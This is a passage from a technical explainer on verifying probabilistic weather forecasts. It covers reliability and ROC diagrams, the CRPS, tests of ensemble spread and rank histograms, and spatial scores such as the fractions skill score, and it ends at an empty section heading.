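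The Murphy diagram, which Werner Ehm and colleagues proposed in 2016 and Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend, extends this idea by plotting the average loss for every possible threshold. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, every user should prefer that forecaster, who will also do better on every proper score. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the user. The area under the curve is the Brier score, so the score averages the loss over users with all possible thresholds.

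Verifiers usually add a histogram of how often the forecaster issued each probability. It shows sharpness, which the reliability curve leaves out. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to its seasonal forecasts, points out that a system whose histogram peaks near the climatological frequency offers planners little beyond climatology, however reliable it is. In the rain example, the histogram has two equal bars far from 35%, so the forecasts are sharp, though part of that sharpness is unjustified.

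### Sampling bars and the choice of bins

Even a perfectly reliable forecaster's points will not lie exactly on the diagonal, because of chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced bars that show how far chance alone can move each point. To compute them, the verifier assumes that every stated probability is correct, draws random outcomes with those probabilities, and records the resulting frequencies. Repeating this many times gives the range that each bar shows.

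For 100 forecasts of 20%, 95% of the simulated frequencies lie between about 12% and 28%. For 100 forecasts of 80%, the range is about 72% to 88%. The observed frequencies of 10% and 60% fall outside these ranges, so chance is a poor explanation for either. If each group had only 10 forecasts, the ranges would be 0% to 50% and 50% to 100%, and the same observed frequencies would be consistent with perfect reliability.

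These calculations treat every case as independent, but weather outcomes rarely are. One storm can bring rain to fifty stations on the same day, and those fifty outcomes are much weaker evidence than fifty from separate storms, so bars that ignore this dependence are too narrow.

Real forecasters also use more than two probabilities, so verifiers sort the forecasts into bins. *Probability Verification*, a plotting tool from NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, uses ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. Ten is a convention, and the number of bins can matter a great deal. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

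Bins that are too wide or too narrow can both mislead. Suppose rain follows 30% of a forecaster's 20% forecasts and 70% of an equal number of 80% forecasts. Putting all these forecasts in one bin would give an average forecast and an observed frequency of 50%, so the forecaster would look perfectly reliable. If every forecast instead gets its own bin, every observed frequency is 0% or 100%. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty, the largest value it can take. The forecaster appears to separate wet days from dry ones perfectly but to be badly unreliable, whatever the real quality of the forecasts. Bins with only a few forecasts also tend to inflate both terms.

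AI researchers have the same problem with bins. They commonly report an "expected calibration error", the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins. In the rain example, it is 0.15. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a review which found that the error varies significantly with the bins used, and that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not.

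### Letting the data choose the bins

The 2021 paper on Niamey proposes a method called CORP that leaves the analyst no bins to choose. It assumes only that events should not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. The calculation uses an old procedure for this kind of fit, known as isotonic regression:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest probability and give each its own outcome, 0 or 1.
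2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.

Suppose five forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The event happened after the 30% forecast but not after the 40% forecast, so these two merge into a bin with a frequency of 50%. The fitted values are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. A CORP diagram plots these against the original forecasts, and its flat stretches are the bins. In the CORP bins for ECMWF's ensemble at Niamey, rain followed 12.5% of forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% of forecasts between 40% and 81%.

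The fitted values also provide a new way to split the score. Verifiers calculate the score for the original forecasts, for the fitted values, and for a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. Miscalibration is how much the fitted values improve on the original forecasts, and discrimination is how much they improve on the constant forecast. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score. For any proper score, the original score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration.

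In the rain example the observed frequencies, 10% and 60%, already rise with the forecast. The fitted values are simply those two numbers and their Brier score is 0.165, so miscalibration is 0.19 − 0.165 = 0.025 and discrimination is 0.2275 − 0.165 = 0.0625, the same as Murphy's terms. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, an earlier version of the work, prove that the two methods agree whenever the observed frequencies do not fall as the forecast rises. They also give scores for four kinds of forecast at Niamey on 86 days in the rainy season of 2016, with an uncertainty of 0.244:

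| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model using past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

ECMWF's ensemble had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast. But it discriminated better than the extended climatology, and its score was poor because its probabilities didn't match how often it actually rained, which is much easier to correct than a lack of information. The statistical model was best on every measure, which fits the known difficulty of predicting rain in tropical Africa with global physics-based models.

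The method fits its values to the same data it then scores, so even a reliable forecaster will usually show some miscalibration, and 86 days is few enough for this to matter. It also assumes that frequencies never fall as the forecast rises. If rain became rarer as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, the diagram would hide this by showing a flat line there. Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands that serve the same purpose as Bröcker and Smith's bars and also assume independent cases. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) extends the approach beyond yes-or-no events to forecasts of averages and other quantities.

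Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared AI and physics-based models using a version of this split weighted towards extremes. They found that the models discriminated record-breaking events about equally well and differed mainly in miscalibration.

### The ROC curve

Reliability diagrams group cases by forecast, while the relative operating characteristic (ROC) groups them by outcome. These are the two ways to split Murphy and Winkler's joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. Engineers and psychologists had used the ROC for decades before Mason proposed it for weather forecasts in 1982.

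To draw the curve, the verifier turns the probabilities into yes-or-no warnings at every possible threshold and calculates two numbers each time. The hit rate is the share of rainy days that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of dry days that had one. In the example there are three possibilities:

- Never warn: both rates are 0.
- Warn only when the forecast is 80%: the hit rate is 60/70 = 0.857 and the false alarm rate is 40/130 = 0.308.
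- Always warn: both rates are 1.

The diagram has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical, and two straight lines join these three points. The curve for a forecaster with no skill follows the diagonal, while a perfect forecaster's curve runs up the left edge and along the top. The height of the middle point above the diagonal, 0.857 − 0.308 = 0.549, is the score Peirce proposed in 1884.

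The area under the curve is 0.775. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting ties as half. The rainy day's forecast is higher in 60 × 90 = 5,400 of the 70 × 130 = 9,100 possible pairs, and 3,300 pairs are ties, so the area is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100 = 0.775. Useless forecasts have an area of 0.5. In ECMWF's guide, a set of forecasts of unusually cold weather in Europe had an area of 0.859 for days 5 to 11 and 0.593 for days 19 to 32.

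The ROC area depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the 20% forecasts were relabeled as 10% and the 80% forecasts as 60%, the same days would have the higher forecasts, so the area would still be 0.775. It would also be 0.775 if they were relabeled as 1% and 2%, although in a town where it rains on 35% of days those forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.337 and a skill of −48%. A reliability diagram would show that these forecasts are far too low, but the ROC curve would not. Conversely, a forecaster who said 35% every day would have a single point exactly on the reliability diagonal but a ROC area of 0.5.

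The solar flare forecasts show the same contrast in practice. The Korean agency's forecasts had a miscalibration of 0.007 and a discrimination of 0.035, while Trinity College Dublin's had 0.034 and 0.052. A reader who saw only the reliability diagram would choose the Korean forecasts, while one who saw only the ROC curve would choose the Dublin ones. The Dublin forecasts are probably the better choice for someone with enough past cases to correct the probabilities, since correction can remove miscalibration but cannot add discrimination, but someone who has to use the probabilities as issued has a reason to choose the Korean ones.

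The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that prove false, and some authors abbreviate both as FAR. In the rain example, the rate is 0.308 and the ratio is 0.4. The two can differ widely for rare events. Of Finley's tornado forecasts, 72% were false alarms, but his false alarm rate was only 2.6% because there were so many occasions without a tornado. A ROC curve for a rare event can therefore look excellent even when most warnings are wrong.

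### Temperature and the CRPS

Temperature forecasts concern a quantity, so they need a score for a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is built from Brier scores. For any threshold z, an ensemble implies a probability that the temperature will be z or lower, namely the share of members at or below z. The observation gives the outcome, and the squared difference is a Brier score for that threshold. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

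CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed temperature y is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three ensemble members predict 18, 20 and 22°C and the observed temperature is 21°C. Between 18 and 20°C, F is 1/3 and the outcome is 0, which contributes 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22. Between 20 and 21°C, F is 2/3 and the outcome is still 0, which contributes (2/3)² = 0.44. Between 21 and 22°C, F is still 2/3 but the outcome is 1, which contributes (1/3)² = 0.11. All other thresholds contribute nothing, so the CRPS is 0.78°C.

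In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018) give an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. The CRPS is the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random, allowing the same one twice. In the example this is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. For a single forecast the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the absolute error. A single forecast of 20°C would have scored 1.0°C, so the ensemble did better than its middle member. Spreading the members out lowers the score only if it does not move them too far from the observation, which is why the CRPS, like the Brier score, is proper.

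### Thin bins and pooled climates

An especially common misreading of a reliability diagram is to trust a bin with few cases. In ECMWF's six-day rain forecasts, a stated 90% chance of more than 20 mm came true about 80% of the time, while a stated 90% chance of more than 1 mm came true 60% of the time. The ensemble issued very few such confident forecasts of heavy rain, and the guide advises very little confidence in that part of the curve, so the difference is weak evidence that the ensemble is more reliable for heavy rain.

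The second misreading is harder to spot because it can persist however many cases are scored. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where weather is unpredictable and forecasters can only state each island's climatology. Suppose the chance of a warm day is 90% on one island and 10% on the other. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.09. If a verifier pools the islands, the overall frequency of warm days is 50% and the baseline scores 0.25. Simply because the forecasters know which island is which, their forecasts then appear to have a skill of 64% and an ROC area of 0.9.

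Hamill had made this mistake himself in an earlier comparison of ensembles, where he published a ROC curve that made five-day wind forecasts look far better than experience suggested.

The same error could have occurred in the rain example if the 200 forecasts had not all been for one town. If all the 20% forecasts had come from a dry town and all the 80% forecasts from a wet one, the table would look identical, but the towns' own climatologies would score 0.09 and 0.24, or 0.165 on average. The skill would be 1 − 0.19 / 0.165 = −15% instead of 16%. The ROC area within each town would be 0.5, because the forecast there never changed.

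Pooling seasons can mislead in the same way as pooling places. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately, or at least computing the baseline separately before averaging. Another solution is to define the event relative to the local climate. In ECMWF's cold-weather forecasts, the event is a temperature in the coldest third for the place and season, which happens about a third of the time everywhere.

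## Checking whether an ensemble's spread matches its error

A reliability diagram tests an ensemble's probabilities for one event at a time, such as more than 1 mm of rain. Meteorologists also test whether the ensemble's members are spread out by the right amount. If the members are too close together, users will trust the forecast too much, and if they are too far apart, users will prepare for unlikely weather.

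In a reliable ensemble, the truth should be statistically indistinguishable from a member. If ten members' temperatures and the true temperature were written on eleven unmarked cards, nobody should be able to pick out the true card more than one time in eleven over many forecasts. This property is formally called exchangeability. *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* (Bröcker and Kantz, 2011) defines a set of variables as exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

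### The spread-error relation

Suppose that on a given day the truth and the n members are all independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The ensemble mean then misses the truth for two reasons. The truth lies away from the centre of the distribution, by a squared distance that averages σ². The ensemble mean also lies away from the centre, because it averages only n draws, and this adds σ²/n. The two deviations are independent, so their squares add:

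expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/n = (n + 1)/n × σ²

Nobody knows σ², but the variance of the members estimates it without bias if one divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. Averaging over many forecasts gives the test:

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × mean ensemble variance

With ten members and a mean variance of 4.0, a perfect ensemble has an expected squared error of 4.4. A verifier who forgets both corrections for ensemble size divides by n instead of n − 1 and gets a variance of 3.6. Comparing this with 4.4, the verifier wrongly concludes that the ensemble is too narrow. With 50 members, the same mistake produces a gap of only 4%. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, a 2009 seminar paper, Leutbecher advises making the corrections for ensembles of 20 members or fewer. He cites a comparison of ten-member ensembles from Canada,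 the United States and ECMWF in May and June 2002. All three had too much spread early in the forecast and too little later, but ECMWF's later shortfall was fairly moderate after allowing for ensemble size.

ECMWF has since come much closer to passing this test. *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability* (Rodwell, 2016) compares the centre's ensemble forecasts of 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere in 1996, 2005 and 2014. The error fell at every lead time, and the spread matched it better. Rodwell credits many small changes, including better observations, random perturbations to the model's physics, and starting states from an ensemble of analyses.

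### Bias and the reliability budget

The test assumes that the forecasts have no systematic error and that the true values are known. Suppose the ten-member ensemble has a mean squared error of 6.4 when measured against thermometers whose error variance is 1.0. Subtracting the observation error leaves 5.4. The ensemble's variance accounts for only 4.4 of this, leaving a gap of 1.0, so the ensemble looks too narrow. But if the forecasts are always 1°C too warm, the bias adds 1² = 1.0 to the squared error, which explains the whole gap.

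Rodwell and colleagues developed a reliability budget that separates these contributions:

mean squared departure from observations = bias² + ensemble variance + observation error variance + residual

The ensemble variance here includes the correction for ensemble size. In the example, the budget is 6.4 = 1.0 + 4.4 + 1.0 + 0. Rodwell warns that developers who leave out the bias may wrongly increase the spread to match the error. Here they would raise the members' variance from 4.0 to 4.9. The forecasts would still be 1°C too warm, and if someone later corrected the bias, the ensemble would be too wide.

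Verifiers have to compute the budget at each location before averaging over a region, since a warm bias in one place and a cold bias in another would otherwise cancel. Any mistake in the assumed observation error also becomes part of the residual. The data assimilation software PDAF has included a routine that computes the budget since version 3.0.

The budget can reveal faults that a hemispheric average hides. Rodwell used it on 54 cases between November 2013 and May 2015 when the weather over North America favoured large thunderstorm systems. Forecasts for Europe six days after such weather are often poor. He compared 12-hour forecasts of wind at the height where airliners cruise with measurements from aircraft. The ensemble's variance was larger than usual around the Great Lakes, but the departures grew much more, leaving a residual about twice the ensemble variance. Aircraft measure wind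 accurately and fly there often, so he judged observation error an unlikely explanation. The random perturbations may have been too weak, or the model may have released the storms' heat too low in the atmosphere.

He also compared spread with error in the usual way for the five-day forecasts from the same cases. The comparison suggested too little spread near western Europe, but the result was not statistically significant. By day five, errors from many places have mixed and travelled thousands of kilometres, so a fault is easier to find and trace in the first hours.

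An ensemble can also have too much spread in particular kinds of weather. Rodwell and Wernli (2022), in *Uncertainty growth and forecast reliability during extratropical cyclogenesis*, examined two-day forecasts for the North Atlantic in the winter of 2020/21, replacing observation error in the budget with the uncertainty of the analysis. ECMWF's ensemble had too much variance, and the excess was associated with developing storms. ECMWF was adding extra perturbations to the starting states to increase spread over the first two days, and in such storms these perturbations could account for up to a quarter of the two-day spread. Rodwell and Wernli suggest that better estimates of the initial uncertainty may have made perturbations of that size unnecessary.

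### Whether larger spread predicts larger error

An ensemble can pass the average test even if its spread doesn't help identify which forecasts to trust. Suppose a large ensemble has a spread of 1°C on half of all days and 3°C on the other half, so its mean variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5°C². If the typical error is also 1°C on the first set of days and 3°C on the second, the spread is informative. If the typical error is √5 (about 2.2°C) every day, the spread doesn't help predict which days will have larger errors. The ensemble passes in both cases because the mean squared error is also 5°C².

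A binned spread-skill plot distinguishes the two cases. Leutbecher sorts all forecasts, at every grid point and date, by spread and divides them into 20 bins with equal numbers of forecasts. For each bin he plots the root mean square error of the ensemble mean against the spread. A reliable ensemble's points lie on the diagonal. The useless ensemble above would produce a horizontal line.

He used this method to compare four centres' forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern mid-latitudes in the winter of 2008/09. One day ahead, the Canadian ensemble represented its own uncertainty best, with points closest to the diagonal. The ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and NCEP had too much spread where spread was large and too little where it was small. Yet the Canadian ensemble's mean had the largest error of the four. The ECMWF ensemble's mean had the smallest error, and the ensemble also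 had the best CRPS.

The correlation between spread and error, which researchers long used as a check, is low even for a perfect ensemble, because the spread gives the typical size of the error and the actual error is a random draw. With normally distributed errors, the informative ensemble above has a correlation of only 0.51 between its spread and the size of its error. On days with a spread of 3°C, the error is still below 1°C about a quarter of the time. If the spread varied between 1.8 and 2.2°C instead, a perfect ensemble's correlation would be 0.13.

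The correlation therefore depends heavily on how much predictability varies from day to day, which is a property of the atmosphere. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* calls this perhaps the measure's most fatal limitation. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, likewise expect spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small for the place and season. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that an error forecast based on spread should itself be a probability distribution.

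Leutbecher tested how much daily changes in spread improve a forecast by comparing ECMWF's ensemble with a simpler forecast that had the same mean but took its uncertainty from past errors, so its spread did not respond to the day's weather. For winds about 1.5 km up, the ensemble's advantage at five days was equivalent to 4 hours of lead time on the CRPS and 11 hours on the logarithmic score, which penalizes badly estimated uncertainty more. At two days, it was 1.5 hours on the CRPS and zero on the logarithmic score. The ensemble's total five-day advantage over a single forecast on the CRPS was 21 hours, most of which came from averaging the members. These figures are for one season and an old version of the ensemble, whose spread was known to be unreliable at short lead times.

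### The rank histogram

The rank histogram tests exchangeability more directly. For each forecast, the verifier sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the truth falls among them. Ten members give eleven possible positions, from below the lowest member to above the highest. If the truth is indistinguishable from a member, each position is equally likely. Over many forecasts, each should then receive about 9% of the cases, and the histogram should be flat.

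The truth will fall outside the range of even a perfect ten-member ensemble in 2/11, or 18%, of cases. For ECMWF's 51 members the figure is 2/52, or about 4%. A single outcome outside the ensemble's range is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

Departures from flatness have standard interpretations:

- A U shape means that the truth falls outside the members or near their edges too often, which usually indicates too little spread.
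- A dome means that the truth falls in the middle too often, which indicates too much spread.
- A slope indicates bias. If the members are too cold, the truth tends to be warmer than most of them and the bars rise to the right, as a lesson on the meteorological training site MetEd illustrates.

Observation error can also produce a U shape, because it scatters the readings more widely than the truth. Verifiers can allow for it by adding random noise of the same size to each member before sorting.

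Thomas Hamill warned in 2001, in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, that these interpretations can fail. If an ensemble has the right spread but is too warm on half of all days and too cold on the other half, the observed temperature will often rank near the bottom of the ensemble on the first set of days and near the top on the second. The combined histogram is then U-shaped, but increasing the spread would be the wrong remedy. If there is also a third set of days on which the ensemble is much too wide, those days add a dome that can fill in the middle of the U. The histogram can then be flat even though the ensemble was either biased or too wide every day.

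### How an unreliable ensemble can pass both tests

Forecasting centres still rely heavily on both tests when they monitor and tune their ensembles. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass both while its members vary too much or too little from one day to the next. For example, an ensemble that predicts a heatwave for every mild warm spell varies too much.

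They start from exchangeability, which requires three things of the means, variances and correlations, calculated over many forecasts for one place and lead time:

1. A member has the same mean as the truth.
2. A member has the same variance over time as the truth.
3. Two members have the same correlation with each other as a member has with the truth.

Let V be the variance of a member over time, T the variance of the truth, r the correlation between two members and R the correlation between a member and the truth. For a large ensemble with no bias,

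mean ensemble variance = V(1 − r)

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = T + Vr − 2R√(VT)

The ensemble variance and the squared error are equal if the second and third conditions hold, but they can also be equal if both conditions fail and the effects cancel. This happens, for example, when the truth has a variance of 1, each member has a variance of 1.44, and the members have a correlation of 0.60 with one another and 0.5367 with the truth. The ensemble variance is then 1.44 × 0.40 = 0.576, and the squared error is 1 + 0.864 − 1.288 = 0.576. The ensemble passes the check although its members' variance is 44% too high and they correlate more strongly with one another than with the truth. If all the distributions are normal, its rank histogram is also flat.

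Users would notice the fault on unusual days. When this ensemble's mean is 2°C above normal, the actual temperature is on average only 1.5°C above normal. The ensemble gives a 50% chance of exceeding 2°C above normal, but if the distributions are Gaussian, the temperature does so only 24% of the time. On days when the ensemble mean is close to normal, the members are spread slightly too widely, so spread and error still match when averaged over all days.

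Dirkson and Buehner confirmed the cancellation in simulations with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. The members' variance was four times that of the truth in one simulation and 60% of it in another. Both ensembles still had matching spread and error, a flat rank histogram and a residual of about zero in the reliability budget. Reliability diagrams showed the faults. For a threshold that the truth exceeded 5% of the time, the first ensemble's probabilities were far too high and the second's far too low. Grouping the forecasts by how unusual the ensemble mean is, and drawing a rank histogram for each group, also reveals such faults.

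They found the same pattern in Canada's operational ensemble, which has 20 members. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature at 925 hPa, less than a kilometre up, between 12 July and 12 September, and used a Canadian analysis as the truth. In a large area of the southeastern United States, the members usually varied substantially more than the analysis, but the reliability budget's residual was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank histogram was roughly flat after they removed the mean bias, but the ensemble still forecast temperatures in the top 5% too often. Similar cancellation appeared off British Columbia and west of Greenland. The results cover only one summer and one variable, so they show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is.

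### Tuning to the tests, and three replacement statistics

The risk is greatest when developers adjust an ensemble until it passes. Dirkson and Buehner revisit an example from earlier papers in which the members have a variance of 4, the truth has a variance of 1, and both correlations are 0.9. The ensemble variance is 0.4, below the squared error of 1.0, and the rank histogram is U-shaped, so the ensemble appears to have too little spread on both tests.

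A developer who trusts the two tests might add random noise with a variance of 0.6 to every member. The ensemble variance then rises to 1.0, the histogram becomes flat and the ensemble passes both tests. But the ensemble mean is no more accurate, and the members, which already varied too much, now vary more. Although the ensemble appeared too narrow, the right correction is to reduce its spread by halving every member's departure from normal. This lowers the ensemble variance to 0.1 and the squared error from 1.0 to 0.1.

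A conclusion that an ensemble has too much spread is more reliable than a conclusion that it has too little. In the cases that Dirkson and Buehner calculated, an ensemble with more spread than error always needed less spread, though sometimes it needed other corrections too. A conclusion of too little spread is trustworthy only if the members vary over time by the right amount, or if they vary too little and also agree with one another more than with the truth.

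Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the two tests with three statistics, one for each condition: the difference in mean between members and truth, the difference in variance, and the correlation between members minus their correlation with the truth. All three should be zero. Verifiers who use observations have to subtract the observation error variance when estimating the variance of the truth. For the ensembles above, none of which has a mean bias, the results are:

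| Ensemble | Ensemble variance | Squared error | Difference in variance | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member variance 1.44 | 0.576 | 0.576 | +0.44 | +0.06 |
| Member variance 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| The same, with added noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | +3.6 | −0.06 |
| The same, with departures halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The spread-error relation passes the first, third and fourth ensembles, but only the fourth is reliable.

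Estimating the correlations takes many forecasts. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) examined forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects European winters, from 80 start dates. The forecasts generally passed tests of reliability, but at some lead times the correlation and reliability measures had combinations of values that would be impossible in a very large sample, so chance evidently had a large influence on these measures.

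The three statistics also cover only means, variances and linear correlations. These fully describe normally distributed quantities, and temperature is often close to normal, but rainfall is not. The statistics do not test whether spread changes correctly from day to day, either. The ensemble whose spread alternated between 1 and 3°C while its typical error stayed at 2.2°C could score zero on all three, so verifiers still need the binned spread-skill plot to detect this fault.

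## Scoring forecasts that put the weather in the wrong place

The scores described so far compare a forecast with the outcome one place at a time. This works poorly for showers, thunderstorms and other small features, because a forecast can get a storm's size and strength right but put it in the wrong grid cells.

### The double penalty

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on each of ten grid cells, but the forecast puts it on ten neighbouring cells instead. The forecast is 10 mm too low in ten cells and 10 mm too high in ten others, so the summed squared error is 20 × 10² = 2,000. A forecast of no rain is wrong only in the ten cells where rain fell, so its error is 1,000. By this measure the dry forecast is better, although the misplaced one would have been far more useful to anyone preparing for floods in the area.

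Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a single misplacement counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The same happens when a storm is forecast for the right place at the wrong hour, or any event for the wrong date. *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) mentions a related fault, which is that cell-by-cell scores are poor at distinguishing near hits from large displacements. In the example, the error is 2,000 whether the rain is 20 km or 500 km away.

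The problem became serious as model grids became finer. A model with a grid spacing of 100 km cannot represent an individual thunderstorm, so it cannot misplace one. Mass and colleagues reported in 2002 that reducing the spacing below 10 to 15 km generally made forecasts more realistic but did not necessarily improve their scores.

### The fractions skill score

Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, proposed comparing how much of an area is rainy instead of which cells are. Their fractions skill score (FSS) takes four steps:

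1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 mm in six hours, and mark every cell 1 if its rain exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Do this for the forecast and for a radar map.
2. Around each cell, draw a square window and calculate the fraction of its cells marked 1. This gives a forecast fraction M and an observed fraction O for every cell.
3. Add up the squared differences between M and O.
4. Divide by the largest value this sum could have, and subtract the result from 1.

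FSS = 1 − Σ(M − O)² / (ΣM² + ΣO²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose rainy windows never overlap the observed ones scores 0.

The simplest case is one rainy cell on a line, with the forecast d cells away and a window w cells wide. Each set of fractions then equals 1/w at w positions and zero elsewhere. If w is larger than d, the two sets overlap at w − d positions, where they agree. At d positions on either side they differ by 1/w. The sum of squared differences is therefore 2d/w², its largest possible value is 2w/w², and

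FSS = 1 − d/w

If the displacement is three cells, the score is 0 with a window of three cells, 0.4 with five and 0.67 with nine. It reaches 0.5 when the window is twice the displacement.

Roberts and Lean found the same relation for a long, narrow band of rain. They treat the window size at which the score reaches about 0.5 as the forecast's smallest useful scale. They also justify this target by saying that a forecast with the overall rain frequency f in every cell would score 0.5 + f/2 at the scale of a single cell. But their formula gives 2f/(1 + f), or about 0.02 when rain covers 1% of the area, so the link with displacement is the better reason for the target.

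They used the score to test whether finer grids improve forecasts. They ran the Met Office's model with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km on ten days with summer showers or thunderstorms in 2003 and 2004, starting every run from the same 12 km state. The 1 km model was the most skilful at all scales above about 10 to 15 km. It reached useful skill at scales of 40 to 70 km, about 10 to 20 km smaller than the 12 km model needed, and it improved most on heavy, localised rain. The 4 km model was little better than the 12 km one. Even the best model was useful only at scales dozens of times its grid spacing, and a cell-by-cell score would have missed its advantage.

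### How the score responds to other errors

A low FSS can't show whether the rain was misplaced, had the wrong shape or covered too much or too little area. A forecast with twice as much rainy area as observed can score at most 0.8, even if the window covers the whole map. Verifiers can remove the effect of this difference in area with a percentile threshold, for example by marking the wettest 5% of cells in each map.

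*Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows another reason percentile thresholds matter. Antonio rewrote the FSS in terms of the means, standard deviations and correlation of the fractions, then changed one at a time. If the standard deviation of the observed fractions equals their mean, and their correlation with the forecast fractions is 0.5, a forecast with the right frequency and amount of variation scores 0.75. Forecasting rain 30% too often, with the variation unchanged, raises the score to 0.77. If the correlation is zero, forecasting rain 73% too often raises it from 0.50 to 0.58. A developer who tunes a model to the FSS with a fixed threshold could therefore make it forecast rain too often.

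The score still favours smooth forecasts to some extent. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, reducing the variation of the forecast fractions by 35% also raises the score from 0.75 to 0.77. Antonio found a larger effect in the Brier divergence skill score, a newer window-based score that uses an independent baseline such as climatology but does not reward forecasting rain too often. His calculations vary each error separately, but errors in real forecasts tend to change together.

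*Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026) tests rainfall models over the western Himalaya with two schemes for representing clouds too small for the grid. For days with more than 35 mm of rain, the Kain–Fritsch scheme had a hit rate of 0.68 and the Tiedtke scheme 0.53. But Tiedtke had the higher FSS for windows three or more cells wide, because Kain–Fritsch produced too much heavy rain. This is compatible with Antonio's result, since over-forecasting can raise the hit rate to 1 but raises the FSS only up to a point.

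### Comparing storms as objects

A forecaster comparing forecast and observed rain maps might say that the forecast storm was too far east and too big. Object-based methods turn this kind of judgment into numbers. The best known, the Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE), smooths each map, applies a threshold and treats each connected area that remains as an object. It then matches forecast objects with observed ones and compares their properties. The website of MesoVICT, an international project that tested such methods, lists the distance between the objects' centres, the ratio of their areas, the difference in their angles and the area where they overlap. Unmatched objects count as misses or false alarms.

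MODE can therefore separate a location error from a size error, which the FSS cannot do. But its results depend on the smoothing, the threshold and the matching rules. If one large storm in the forecast corresponds to three small ones on the radar, the verifier has to decide whether to merge the three. Roberts and Lean add that forecasts must already be fairly good for the matches to be clear.

The structure-amplitude-location score (SAL), which Wernli and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids matching. It gives three numbers for a chosen area, such as a river basin, and all three are zero for a perfect forecast:

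- Amplitude is the difference between forecast and observed average rain, divided by the mean of the two. A forecast of 6 mm where 4 mm fell gets 2/5 = 0.4, and a completely dry forecast gets −2.
- Structure compares the shapes of the objects. For each object, SAL divides the total rain by the peak, which gives a larger number for wide, flat areas of rain than for small, intense ones. If the forecast and observed objects both contain 100 mm in total, but the forecast peak is 5 mm and the observed peak 20 mm, the numbers are 20 and 5. Their difference divided by their mean is 1.2, so the forecast rain is much too widespread and weak.
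- Location adds the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, as a share of the longest distance across the area, to a term for how far the objects lie from the centre.

In the example of the ten misplaced cells, structure and amplitude would be zero and only location would show an error. But SAL cannot show which storm the forecast missed. If two equal storms occur north and south of a city, and the forecast puts them equally far east and west of it, all three numbers can be zero.

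### Moving the forecast until it fits

Field-deformation methods measure displacement by shifting and stretching the forecast map until it matches the observed map as closely as possible. The size of the shifts is the location error, and the remaining difference is the intensity error. These methods can show that the forecast put a whole front 80 km too far west, or moved one end of it too fast. They work less well when the forecast misses a storm entirely, since there is no forecast rain to move. If large shifts are allowed, they can also move a forecast storm onto an unrelated observed storm.

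Distance measures are simpler. The Hausdorff distance, for example, is the largest distance from a rainy cell in either map to the nearest rainy cell in the other. It distinguishes a 20 km displacement from a 500 km one, but one stray rainy cell can determine the result.

### What the comparison projects found

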